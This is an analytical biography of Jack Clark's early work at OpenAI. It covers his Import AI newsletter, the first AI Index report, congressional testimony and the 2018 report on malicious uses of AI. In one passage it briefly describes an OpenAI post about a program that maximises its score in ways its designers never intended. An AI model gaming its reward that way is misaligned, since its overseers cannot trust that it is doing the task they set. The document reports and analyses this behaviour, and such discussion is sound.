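# Jack Clark's public writing and policy work at OpenAI, 2016 to 2018

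## Joining OpenAI and starting Import AI, August to December 2016

Jack Clark is a former technology journalist who works on AI policy. In August 2016 he left Bloomberg News to become strategy and communications director of OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco. He was its policy director by June 2019, and he later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Between 2016 and 2018 he started Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research, helped found the AI Index (a Stanford-based project that collects data on AI activity and technical progress), co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI and testified to Congress. The newsletter came first and is by far the fullest record of his thinking in 2016.

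### From Bloomberg to OpenAI

Clark covered data centres before he covered AI. According to Roush (2016), *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*, he worked for ZDNet and as a freelancer, then spent 19 months at The Register, a technology news site, covering data systems and cloud networks. Bloomberg hired him in August 2014 to write about Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce, and by 2016 he was covering Google and AI. Clark now says he was "the world's only neural network reporter" there. Neural networks are the layered, trainable programs behind most modern AI, and few newsrooms then treated them as a beat.

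Clark's editor, Barr (2025), recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that Clark asked him for a walk and told him he was leaving for OpenAI. Barr called it a terrible idea. Clark had a fairly stable job, while OpenAI was obscure, had little visible direction and, as far as Barr could see, could fund itself only by asking Elon Musk for more money. Barr admits that he also selfishly wanted to keep a reporter who was good at covering Google and AI, and who used to tell him to "just read the research papers".

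This was reasonable advice given OpenAI's situation in mid-2016. It was a non-profit less than a year old. Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion AI company* (2016) reported backing of over $1 billion and named Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Sam Altman as sponsors, but the staff was tiny. OpenAI's *Team update* gave the headcount as 45 in January 2017, after several rounds of hiring.

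Clark launched Import AI with *Issue 1* (Clark, 2016) on 1 August, before he announced his job at OpenAI, and this order bears on how independent the newsletter was. On 2 August Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague, messaged him to ask whether he had left. Clark replied that he had, and that he would take a couple of months to study AI and then quit journalism for something else connected to it, because "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the reply aloud ten years later on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). Roush puts Clark's departure about a week after the messages; a notice period would explain the gap. Clark announced the OpenAI job on Twitter on 16 August. OpenAI's own notice also introduced Dario Amodei, later Clark's co-founder at Anthropic, and defined Clark's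 job as "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy".

On 22 August, Clark (2016) told newsletter readers in *Issue 4* that he was joining OpenAI. The news appeared near the bottom, under the heading "OpenAI imports Jack". He said that he would start in a few weeks, that the work "basically entails explaining AI to the world", and that he would keep writing Import AI in his spare time.

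Clark started the newsletter shortly before he joined OpenAI. If Barr remembers the conversation correctly, Clark already had OpenAI in mind when he resigned, so he probably knew where he was going when he sent out the first issue. Issues 2 and 3 both linked to a question-and-answer session by Ian Goodfellow, an OpenAI researcher, without mentioning any connection. The two links matter little, but the timing means that Clark wrote Import AI as an unattached journalist for almost no time.

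### What was in an issue

The first issue had eight items of a few sentences each. In one, Clark shared a riddle from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a computer can work out who a pronoun or question refers to. In another, he recommended a Twitter account that used AI to put smiles on portraits. Within weeks, the items had grown into paragraphs with an argument. In *Issue 10*, Clark responded to the saying that data is the new coal by pointing out that coal is no use without a power station. He cited a DeepMind researcher who worried that £20,000 buys three machines while companies run experiments on hundreds or thousands, and a Google engineer who replied that good open datasets matter far more. Clark mostly agreed with the researcher.

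Clark often reused headings. Under "Free data!" he announced new public datasets, and under "Please build this for me" he asked readers for tools he wanted, such as a program to estimate how much training data a task needs. In issue 11 he suggested a separate, more technical newsletter for OpenAI and asked readers what they would like in it. The next issue included the first "OpenAI bits&pieces", a closing section of company news that appeared in most later issues.

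Clark began including fiction in issue 17, after asking readers whether they wanted something "crazy&weird" and getting a vote in favor. The first story is set in an unlit factory in China in 2025, where learning programs test changes to the production line in simulation, transfer the successful ones to the real robots, and eventually start inventing products. The stories ran first as "Crazy&Weird", in issue 21 as "Tech Micro Tales", and from issue 22 as "Tech Tales". A reader, Jack Galler, wrote the one in issue 19. The same week, Clark published *Issue 19.5*, a short special from the NIPS machine-learning conference. It had no story, but he promised one in the next full edition.

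Nearly all the stories open with a year and a place in square brackets, rarely more than a decade in the future, and many take a technique from the news items and put it in a house or office. Issue 18 covered software that turns one kind of image into another, and in its story an architect demonstrates a house whose walls change colour to match the client's jacket. In issue 22, Clark linked to an OpenAI post on faulty reward functions, where a program trained to maximise a score does so in a way its designers never wanted. In that week's story, a developer is awake at two in the morning because his company's inventory system is ordering enormous quantities of butter. The story matches the post only loosely, since its problem comes from carelessly joined software. By early 2017 the stories had grown longer and darker. In issue 29, Clark imagined drones scattering thousands of listening chips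 over an embassy in Beijing.

Issue 17 also has the best example of how Clark handled research. OpenAI had published a paper called RL², and within about two weeks DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had published a very similar one, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Clark began with television, the telephone and the gene-editing method CRISPR, each of which, he wrote, several people had invented at roughly the same time. He argued that when scientists with different perspectives reach the same idea, it is probably useful. He then introduced the two papers and explained the method they share.

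Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts to earn more. Normally a researcher chooses the rule for adjusting, and the agent starts each task from scratch. In these two papers, the agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The researchers train it across many tasks and keep feeding it information about how it is doing on the current one. This slow training sets the network's weights. Clark wrote that different weights correspond to different learning algorithms, so the network in effect learns a procedure for learning. Within a single task, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change. These are the numbers passing through the network at that moment, and different activations correspond to different ways of behaving. Clark compared this approach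 to giving a machine a general-purpose part that it can retune for many jobs, whereas the older approach gave it a specialised part to calibrate for one job.

After describing the mechanism, Clark wrote that greater flexibility of this sort was "a key point on our march towards creating smarter machines". He ended with a list of other near-simultaneous inventions in AI and asked readers to email him more examples.

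Clark explained the method well, and a reader with no mathematics could follow it. His larger inference was weaker, because he wrote that he judged the acceleration of AI partly by how often such coincidences happened, but he had only a list of cases, not a rate. When a field is hiring fast and its researchers read the same preprints, coincidences will become more common even if ideas arrive no faster. He seems to have recognized this problem. In issue 21, about a month later, he conceded that nobody knew how large the problem space was or how the big ideas were spread across it.

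His shorter items could be careless. In issue 17 he proposed a rule that a job is ripe for automation once someone can gather between 10,000 and 100,000 times the data that one worker produces in a career. He gave no source for the numbers, and he listed drivers and radiologists among those "already seeing massive automation". Three issues later he reported that the most conservative experts he spoke to put self-driving trucks about 15 years away, and he included an argument from a former radiologist, Jeff Chang, that replacing radiologists would take about as long.

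But he underestimated progress in language. When the investor Keith Rabois predicted that AI would soon write screenplays and articles indistinguishable from human work, Clark called this unlikely in the short or medium term, because such a system would need to tie words to knowledge of the world. Models that write passable articles arrived in well under a decade. In the 2026 podcast that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Clark called himself a technological pessimist, in the sense that he had expected steady improvement and kept underestimating what sheer computing power would do.

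### Commentator and spokesman

OpenAI paid Clark to speak for it, and in his spare time he wrote Import AI, where he assessed work by OpenAI and others. The 2016 issues have no standing disclosure notice, but he indicated his connection to OpenAI within the text, with a "we" or a note in brackets.

In some of those notes, Clark criticized his employer or declined to credit it for publishing first. In issue 17 he reported that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor behind the image dataset ImageNet, was going to Google full time, and he listed six other prominent academics who had made similar moves. He worried that companies would "cannibalise the academic ecosystem" until it could no longer train enough graduate students. He added that "OpenAI is guilty of this as well", since Pieter Abbeel was spending most of his time there rather than at Berkeley. OpenAI's RL² paper had come out before the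 other group's, but Clark told readers that the order meant nothing because both groups had worked for months.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Clark (2016) opened *Issue 19* of the newsletter with the words "PROTOCOL BREAK FOR OPENAI ANNOUNCEMENT" and news of the launch of Universe, a platform on which AI agents could practise on games, websites and other software. Apart from the opening verb, his description of Universe is practically identical to a sentence in OpenAI's own announcement, which a user, fabio (2016), quoted on a game developers' forum. As OpenAI's communications director, Clark may well have written both.

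The rest of that item is more like his usual work. He argued that strategic advantage in AI was coming to depend less on fixed datasets and more on environments in which agents can act, along with the computing power to run them. He cited Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft, all of which had released or were preparing their own environments. Clark had predicted an "arms race" to release environments some ten weeks earlier, in issue 9, so he had not made up the argument for the launch. But there, too, he credited an OpenAI product, Gym, with an early lead, and he had already accepted the job by then. Readers, and perhaps Clark himself, could not tell whether his opinion had led him to admire OpenAI's strategy or his admiration for the strategy had led him to the opinion.

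The slant shows more in what Clark didn't criticize. He freely teased other companies. In the NIPS special, days after the Universe announcement, he called Amazon's new cashierless shop one of its "annual PR stunts" and admitted that he was playing along. But the remark about Abbeel is the only direct criticism of OpenAI in the year's issues.

His fiercest attack that autumn was on researchers with no tie to OpenAI. Clark (2016) led *Issue 17* with a paper called *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, which he attributed to Shanghai University, though Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who wrote it, were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They had trained a classifier on more than 1,800 photographs of Chinese men. According to Calling Bullshit, a teaching site about misleading uses of data, the researchers collected about 1,100 photographs of non-criminals from the web, and police departments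 supplied just over 700 photographs of criminals. This is a serious design flaw because a classifier can separate the two groups by differences in how people chose and took the pictures, without learning anything about crime.

Clark did not make this point. He called the work "modern phrenology", said he saw "no merit to this paper whatsoever", and was mystified that nobody had warned the researchers against publishing. He invited readers who disagreed to write in and offered to print their letters.

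In issue 18 Clark reported that some readers thought the experiment worth running even if it seemed offensive. He summarised their objections without printing any, and answered that the paper would have needed a much larger section on its ethical and moral context. This was much milder than his attack, since a longer ethics section would not rescue a paper without merit. Wu and Zhang later replied to their critics in general in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They accepted "the need and importance of policing AI research" but complained that some critics had misrepresented their motives. The episode is a weak test of Clark's independence because OpenAI had nothing at stake, but it does show him correcting course in public, which he rarely had occasion to do about his employer.

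### The Twitter account

Clark used his Twitter account, @jackclarkSF, alongside the newsletter. He announced the new job there. Business Insider quoted one tweet saying he was joining because "AI is tremendously important" and another saying OpenAI could do "immense good for the world". He ended the early issues of the newsletter by inviting readers to tweet at him. In issue 8, after a paragraph on what AI still could not do, he pointed them to the replies to one of his tweets for more examples.

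In the week of the US presidential election, Clark also ran a poll asking whether AI, CRISPR or something else would have the biggest effect on the world over the next ten years. More than half of the roughly 700 votes went to AI. He called the poll "terrifically biased and flawed", given who followed him. When he added climate change as an option, the vote split more evenly.

Press reports and the newsletter preserve little of Clark's tweeting from 2016, only the wording of two tweets, his summary of the polls, and a reference to a thread whose contents he did not reproduce. That is too little to show how often he posted, how he argued with people on Twitter, or how much of what he posted was OpenAI business.

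### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

OpenAI first appeared before Congress on 30 November 2016, when Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, chaired by Senator Ted Cruz. Route Fifty (2016) counted four expert witnesses and wrote that organisers had billed the hearing as the first in Congress on AI. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) records only that Cruz thought it was the first. The Register (2016), Clark's former employer, described senators grilling the witnesses on how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

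In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman recommended that companies compete on applications and cooperate on open basic research, that government support public contests and measurements of AI progress, and that industry and government coordinate early on safety, security and ethics. He wanted more public money for basic research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related work in 2015, and he cited evidence from the White House's chief economist that the best level of spending on basic research is two to four times the actual level. As a warning about safety, he cited the internet, whose designers had treated security as an afterthought.

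One passage in Brockman's statement to Congress seems at odds with Clark's newsletter. Nine days after Clark had cited Abbeel and Li as signs that industry was draining universities of researchers, Brockman cited them as proof that "openness enables academia and industry to reinforce each other". Clark had written that Abbeel spent most of his time at OpenAI, while Brockman wrote that he "splits his time". Brockman did ask Congress to help train more AI academics and to allow better salaries on federal grants, so he clearly saw a shortage, but he did not say that laboratories like his were contributing to it. Only Brockman's name is on the statement. Clark's job covered policy, and he called the text "our written submission", but it is unclear how much of it, if any, he wrote.

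Clark gave the hearing very little space in Import AI. He wrote two sentences about it in issue 18, ending "Tune-in!", and two more in issue 19, with links to the video and the text, well below the Universe announcement. He never analyzed the testimony as he had analyzed RL². In issue 20, under the heading "Govbucks for Basic Research, please", he quoted a press report in which Brockman warned that AI expertise and infrastructure could end up inside "just one or a few companies". Elsewhere in the issue, he cited a remark by another witness, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, that the country should watch how many engineers India and China graduate each year.

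Below the Brockman item, Clark linked to an interview he had given to Kim-Mai Cutler of the investment firm Initialized Capital. In it, he argued that nations would use AI to exert strategic power. ACM SIGAI's *Kim-Mai Cutler Interview with Jack Clark* (2017), a note from the computing profession's special interest group on AI, listed the policy issues raised in the interview: inequality, lifelong learning, research funding, and whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

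## Newsletter readership and the first AI Index, 2017

In 2017 Clark kept writing his newsletter, Import AI, and joined the small committee behind the AI Index. He had been asking in the newsletter how to tell how fast AI was progressing, and the Index was an attempt to answer that question.

### How many people read Import AI

Clark gave no readership figure in issues 27 to 29 of his newsletter, from early 2017. In April 2018, the biography that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for his testimony put the audience at "more than ten thousand experts around the world". Clark claims 70,000 readers a week in *About*, the biography on his website, as it stood in February 2026. He says there that his work on the AI Index ended in 2024, so he wrote or revised the text in that year or later.

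That is roughly sevenfold growth, but both numbers are imprecise. "More than ten thousand" is a minimum, and CNAS's *Jack Clark*, a profile on the website of a Washington think tank, still used the phrase after he had left OpenAI, when the true figure was presumably higher. Clark does not explain whether he counts subscribers or people who open the email. Nobody checks the credentials of people who join a mailing list, and the newer biography replaces "experts" with "people".

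### Looking for a yardstick

Clark's early attempts to judge how fast AI was advancing were reasonable but informal, and none produced a number that someone else could check. In issue 16, he suggested that one sign of acceleration was the growing number of components that worked in several fields. For example, Microsoft won the 2015 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a design called a residual network, then used the same design in a speech-recognition breakthrough in 2016. In issue 17, he treated simultaneous discoveries as another sign. In issue 19, he compared computer-generated images in a new paper with images from a year before and decided that the field was on a "Moore's Law-style curve", a reference to the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

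In issue 28, Clark asked, "besides Atari, what are other good measures" of progress in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error? Atari video games had become the standard test because they have scores, they vary widely, and every laboratory can run the same ones. In 2015, DeepMind had trained a system on 49 of them that matched human players on most. The hardest was Montezuma's Revenge, but Clark had reported in issue 17 that a newer DeepMind agent reached 69% of a human baseline on it. Once agents beat people at most of the games, it is hard to tell from the scores which agent is better at anything else. Researchers were already moving to broader platforms such as Universe and DeepMind Lab. Clark wanted a measure that would fully capture agents' "growing capabilities", but he did not have one to propose.

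Other items in that issue show why he found this hard. He wrote that AI researchers were bad at "reproducibility and comparability". He also reported that Google's self-driving cars had gone from 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016. A disengagement occurs when the car's software gives up control or the test driver takes it back. Clark jokingly wondered how the cars would do in a sandstorm in the Middle East. The problem is real, because a company can lower its rate by improving the software or by driving on easier roads. Elsewhere he praised the storage company Backblaze for publishing failure rates for its hard drives, asked readers whose employers held similar data to release it, and offered to help.

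A week later, in issue 29, he described a paper on software that seemed to predict people's gender from their irises. The researchers found that many of the strong results depended on detectors that had learned to spot mascara. Clark added a story, which he called apocryphal, about a military program that recognised Soviet tanks perfectly in tests but failed in use, because every training photograph of a tank also had a cloud in it. He had not raised this flaw about the criminality paper three months earlier.

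### Russell, Ng and LeCun on AI risk

In issue 29, Clark also summarized a dispute over whether AI endangers humanity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried that the world would not take safety research seriously until there was an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He said he had gone through the arguments for ignoring the problem and "none of them hold water". He thought they sounded defensive, and compared the people making them to famous nuclear physicists who denied that their work could lead to weapons.

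Andrew Ng, who then ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, described an "evil AI hype circle" in which people exaggerate the danger, the exaggeration attracts research money, the money supports organisations that fight "evil AI", and their results create more hype. Ng called this "a massive misallocation of resources" and thought it distracted people from the much more serious problem of job losses. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, had said in 2016 that people smart enough to build a superhuman machine would probably not be stupid enough to give it unlimited power.

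Ng, LeCun and Russell were partly addressing different questions. The circle Ng described could operate just as quickly if the danger were real, so he was making a point about motives and budgets and didn't answer Russell. LeCun did answer him, but he assumed that the builders would decide how much power the machine had, which safety researchers doubt.

Clark worried that the subject frightened people so much that they never looked at the research. He cited work on protecting systems from adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them), giving machines better intuitions through logical induction (a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them), and stopping a cleaning robot from damaging a house in order to tidy it. He thought all of this work would make ordinary AI systems more reliable.

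This was a shrewd defence, because Ng and LeCun could accept it without believing in a catastrophe. But it let Clark avoid the question they were arguing about, and he never told readers whether he thought AI might destroy humanity. He urged them to read up on safety and decide for themselves. His sympathies were still fairly clear, since the reading list he recommended came from Russell's centre at Berkeley and he followed it with a notice for an internship there. He had also told readers the week before that he had attended the Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar that January, where participants worked out 23 principles for developing AI.

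### How the AI Index was made

In *Towards the AI Index* (2017), Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, listed the questions people were debating about AI, including whether it would raise productivity, lengthen lives, eliminate jobs or concentrate wealth. He wrote that because the answers were so uncertain, the conversation had to "be anchored in fact", and that even AI researchers struggled to keep track of their own field.

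According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), Shoham conceived the Index and assembled its steering committee, recruiting Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Clark. The committee then hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager. The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which Eric and Mary Horvitz had endowed at Stanford. AI100 published its first report in 2016, on how AI might affect city life by 2030. AI100's faculty director, Russ Altman, said the study needed more continuous measurements to go with its regular reviews.

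AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao paid for the work. The publisher Elsevier and the job sites Indeed and Monster were among those that supplied data. Clark had asked his readers for this kind of release in issue 28. Some of the funders had an obvious interest in AI appearing active, but the published caveats are blunt enough that this doesn't seem to have done much harm.

Calling Clark a cofounder of the Index is fair if the word means one of the four people on its first committee, but misleading if it suggests that the project was his idea. His own phrase, "founding member", is more accurate, and his 2018 biography for Congress said only that he "helps run" it. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) credits the first report to all four committee members and LeGassick. No public breakdown shows who wrote what, so none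 of the report's findings can be credited to Clark in particular.

### What the first report measured

The team published its first report, *AI Index 2017 Annual Report*, on 30 November 2017. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2017) wrote that without data, people were "flying blind" when they talked about AI. They divided their measures into volume of activity ("how much"), technical performance ("how good") and derivative measures, which combine other series. They also listed tasks on which machines had approached or passed human performance, and included comments from experts.

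Journalists repeated the activity figures most. The number of active, venture-backed US startups developing AI systems had risen 14-fold since 2000. SupplyChainBrain, reprinting part of a newspaper column, gives the count for July 2017 as 743, which implies about 50 in 2000. Annual venture investment in these startups had risen only sixfold, so each company received less than half as much on average. However, 2000 was the height of the dot-com boom, which makes it a high baseline for investment. Researchers were publishing more than nine times as many AI papers a year as in 1996, and six times as many computer science papers overall.

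The share of US jobs on Indeed that required AI skills had grown 4.5-fold since January 2013. The team identified these jobs from titles and from keywords in the descriptions. Without the starting share, a reader cannot tell whether AI jobs had become common or were still rare. Some of the rise could also come from employers using new words for old jobs.

The clearest example of technical performance is the ImageNet contest, where the error rate in labelling images fell from 28.5% in 2010 to below 2.5%. People get about 5% wrong. For automatic theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, the team used "tractability", the fraction of leading provers that can solve a given problem, averaged over many problems. Shoham and colleagues warned that this average can fall when a good new prover appears. In an invented example, two provers solve the same eight of ten problems, so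 average tractability is 80%. Then someone builds a third prover that solves only the other two problems. Eight problems now have a tractability of two thirds and two have a tractability of one third, so the average drops to 60%, even though every problem now has a prover that can solve it.

The main derivative measure was the AI Vibrancy Index, meant to capture the "liveliness of AI as a field". It combined AI papers published, enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses at Stanford, and venture investment in AI startups. Because these are measured in different units, the team first expressed each series relative to its level in 2000, then averaged the three. For example, if papers stood at 3 times their 2000 level, enrolment at 5 times and investment at 7 times (invented numbers), the index would be 5.

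The index weights all three series equally, so whichever has grown most since 2000 dominates the result. One series comes from a single university, Stanford, where enrolment dipped in the 2016 academic year because of what the team called "an administrative quirk". In the example above, a dip from 5 to 4 would lower the index by a third of a point, even though nothing about AI had changed. The team called the measure exploratory and hoped others would improve on it.

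The 2017 AI Index also interpreted the three series as showing that universities drove the early growth, that investors noticed around 2010 and had become the main drivers by 2013, and that universities then caught up. The curves can show which series rose first, but not whether one caused another to rise.

### Do the counts show how capable AI is?

A Mother Jones blog post called the Index "sort of disappointing". The writer did not much care that more students were taking AI classes or that there were many AI startups, and argued that the best measures compare software with the average human. The complaint is a good one, because people can put money and effort into a field that is making no progress. Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, thought there was "clearly, an AI bubble". A bubble would raise the counts of startups and job advertisements just as real progress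 would.

In the report's defense, the team never offered those counts as evidence of capability. They kept "how much" separate from "how good", and activity is worth knowing about for its own sake. Brynjolfsson told MIT Technology Review that the next question was how progress would affect the economy and jobs. This defense mostly holds, but it is weaker for the Vibrancy Index, which is built entirely from activity and would rise in a bubble.

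The Mother Jones writer was impressed that computers had almost caught up with people at answering questions about an article, then noticed a chart on which machine translation got worse in 2017. The team had conceded that a real decline was unlikely and that their evaluation scheme was "not perfect". They also warned that matching people on one test implied very little about how a system would do on another. A person who can read Chinese characters probably understands spoken Chinese and knows something about the culture, whereas in 2017 each of those abilities needed a different AI system.

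The team acknowledged that they relied mainly on US data, had no demographic breakdowns, and left out research spending by governments and corporations. They also acknowledged that tracking only well-defined benchmarks might lead them to overestimate technical progress. They had no measure of common-sense reasoning, where there had been too little progress to measure, and no standard benchmarks for dialogue, planning or the continuous control of robots. The report also left Clark's question from issue 28 unanswered. It lists the Atari results among the human-level milestones, with chess, Go and poker, but does not track reinforcement learning over time. None of the data bore directly on the dispute between Russell and Ng.

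Some journalists took the caveats as the main finding. In his Bloomberg View column *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), Leonid Bershidsky concluded that researchers were barely closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades before, and dismissed deep learning as "brute force". Shoham himself had told Stanford's news service that computers lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. That was a fair description of the systems of 2017, but Bershidsky's column has aged badly, because researchers built today's language models by greatly scaling up deep learning.

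### The Index after 2017

The second edition, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), came out in December 2018. Clark was still on the nine-member steering committee, and the project had moved to Stanford's new Human-Centered AI Initiative. The team admitted that the first edition had been "heavily skewed towards North American activities" (quoted in the Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence index*). They blamed a shortage of partners abroad and began to add international data.

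By 2026 the Index had become a long-running series with a much wider scope. Stanford HAI's archive page, *The 2017 AI Index Report*, lists editions for every year up to 2025 except 2020. The 2023 edition covered the training costs of large models, their environmental impact and public opinion, and an online Global Vibrancy Tool shares the Vibrancy Index's name. Clark went on to co-chair the project, and in 2018 he urged Congress to have the government take similar measurements. His own biography dates his involvement from 2017 to 2024.

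## The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report, February 2018

While the AI Index team was collecting data on AI progress, Clark was also helping to write a long report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI. Its subjects included fake video and audio, which had interested him since the first weeks of his newsletter.

In issue 4 (August 2016), Clark described Face2Face, a program that maps one person's expressions onto another person's face in a video, "so you can literally put words into someone else's mouth". He expected it to lead to propaganda, art and memes. In issue 7, he covered DeepMind's new method for generating speech and music. He wrote that propagandists could eventually produce a clip of Barack Obama calling for a universal basic income, or of another leader declaring war. The obstacle was the amount of computation, since the method had to process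 16,000 data points for every second of sound, but Clark expected better software and hardware to make this easier. He spotted the danger early, but he did not ask in either issue whether researchers should publish such tools.

### Who wrote the report

In February 2017 Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ran a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Clark and Dario Amodei took part, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, the participants split into groups to think of ways to misuse AI, and then of defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. Months of research and drafting followed. The report had 26 authors from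 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, which Cussins (2018) wrote for the Future of Life Institute. The institute had paid for part of the work on the report.

The title page lists the authors in order of contribution, with Clark third, after Brundage and Avin, and Amodei last. Clark therefore contributed more than 23 of the other authors did, but the order doesn't show how much more or which passages he wrote. The workshop notes don't help identify his contributions either, because Chatham House rules forbid participants to reveal who said what. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged "many disagreements between the co-authors", so Clark may not have agreed with every line.

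Two shorter texts are better evidence of Clark's own views. He and his colleagues Amodei and Michael Page signed *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), OpenAI's blog post announcing the report. He also wrote a commentary in Import AI.

### The argument

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from techniques that existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between rival developers.

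"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" begins with the properties of AI that matter for security. AI is dual-use, meaning people can use it for civilian or military purposes, and for benefit or harm. A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. AI systems are often efficient, because a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, because extra computing power or copies let it do the task many more times. They can exceed human ability, and they let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish their papers and code, and others often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can tamper with the data a system learns from, or show it an adversarial example.

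*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that, without better defences, AI would change threats in three ways. First, existing threats would expand. The report's main example is phishing, or tricking people into handing over information or money. Generic phishing emails are cheap and rarely work. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim, works much better but takes skilled labour. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each tailored message costs $50 in labour and succeeds one time in three. The attacker then spends $150 per success and will ignore anyone with less than that to steal. If software can write an equally good message for ten cents, the cost per success falls to 30 cents and almost everyone becomes worth attacking.

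New threats would also appear. Most people can't imitate a stranger's voice, and no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. Defenders who adopt AI also give attackers a new target. One successful attack on a server that controls many robots could make them all fail at once.

Third, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

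Clark and his co-authors applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security. In digital security, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though researchers had built demonstrations, including a system that wrote tailored phishing tweets. In physical security, they worried about cheap drones and robots, because defences such as lasers and nets are expensive and tend to protect airports and military bases rather than crowds. In political security, they covered propaganda, surveillance and forged recordings. They thought authentication still had "an edge over forgery technology" but might lose it, which would also help guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Deepfakes, videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, began spreading on Reddit while they were writing.

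The report also includes short fictional scenarios, much like Clark's Tech Tales. In one, a man named Avinash, angry about corruption and cyberattacks, posts rants online, then buys materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. A "predictive civil disruption system" flags him, and a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy. But most of the people flagged by such a system could be innocent. If 100 people in a city of a million were planning violence, a system that was right about 99.9% of people would flag nearly all of them, along with about 1,000 innocent people.

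Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. They thought protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. They also expected large companies and governments to get good defences first, leaving individuals, small businesses and poorer states exposed.

### Recommendations and openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should avoid impeding research unless the benefits justify it. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from computer security, such as red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their flaws.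 More kinds of people should join the discussion.

This is hard to object to, largely because it commits nobody to much. The ideas about openness were more contentious. AI researchers published most of their work freely, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or withhold a result. They pointed out that openness is a matter of degree. A laboratory can release a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, the full source code, or a trained model with instructions. The more it releases, the less skill and computing power others need to copy the result.

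*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed several arrangements for further study. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publication and then decide how much to release. A company could let customers use a system over the internet while keeping the model private, so that it could limit the rate of use and cut off abusers. Trusted organisations could share dangerous results among themselves. Each option has drawbacks. A private model can leak, because an outsider can sometimes reconstruct it by sending it many queries, and keeping it private concentrates power in whoever runs the system. Some people at the workshop thought this concentration was the biggest threat. The report also warned laboratories not to use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked them to give their reasons publicly.

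### Why Clark called AI "omni-use"

Clark introduced the report in *Import AI #83* under the heading "IMPENDING PROBLEM KLAXON". He wrote that people misuse every important technology, from axes to electricity. He thought AI was particularly dangerous because it runs on ordinary hardware, consists mostly of open-source software, and improves through research that anyone can read.

Clark called AI "more than a 'dual-use' technology", coining the word "omni-use". He wrote that this made working out how to regulate AI so that bad people couldn't do bad things with it "(mostly) a non-starter". He wanted new forms of governance, community norms and standards for sharing information instead. He didn't explain why having many uses would rule out regulation, but his reasoning was probably that dual-use controls work by listing sensitive goods and licensing their sale. An image classifier can sort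 fruit, read X-rays or help aim a weapon, so a list that covered AI would also cover a lot of ordinary software.

This is a good argument against licensing AI in general, but a poor one against regulating particular uses, since governments punish telephone fraud without restricting telephones. Brundage and colleagues were more open to using the law than Clark. They suggested that governments might set minimum security standards for drone makers, and asked whether legal definitions of hacking should cover attacks on AI systems. Like Clark, they were wary of broad controls, and they cited export restrictions on cryptography as an example to avoid. They also wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", so Clark's new word mostly added emphasis.

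If AI is too cheap and widespread for laws to control, the norms Clark preferred should be even weaker, since criminals can ignore them without penalty. Norms make more sense as a way to gain time, because a few laboratories were doing much of the most advanced work and could change their habits faster than a legislature could pass a law. But Clark was in charge of policy at one of those laboratories, and relying on researchers rather than regulators was convenient for OpenAI.

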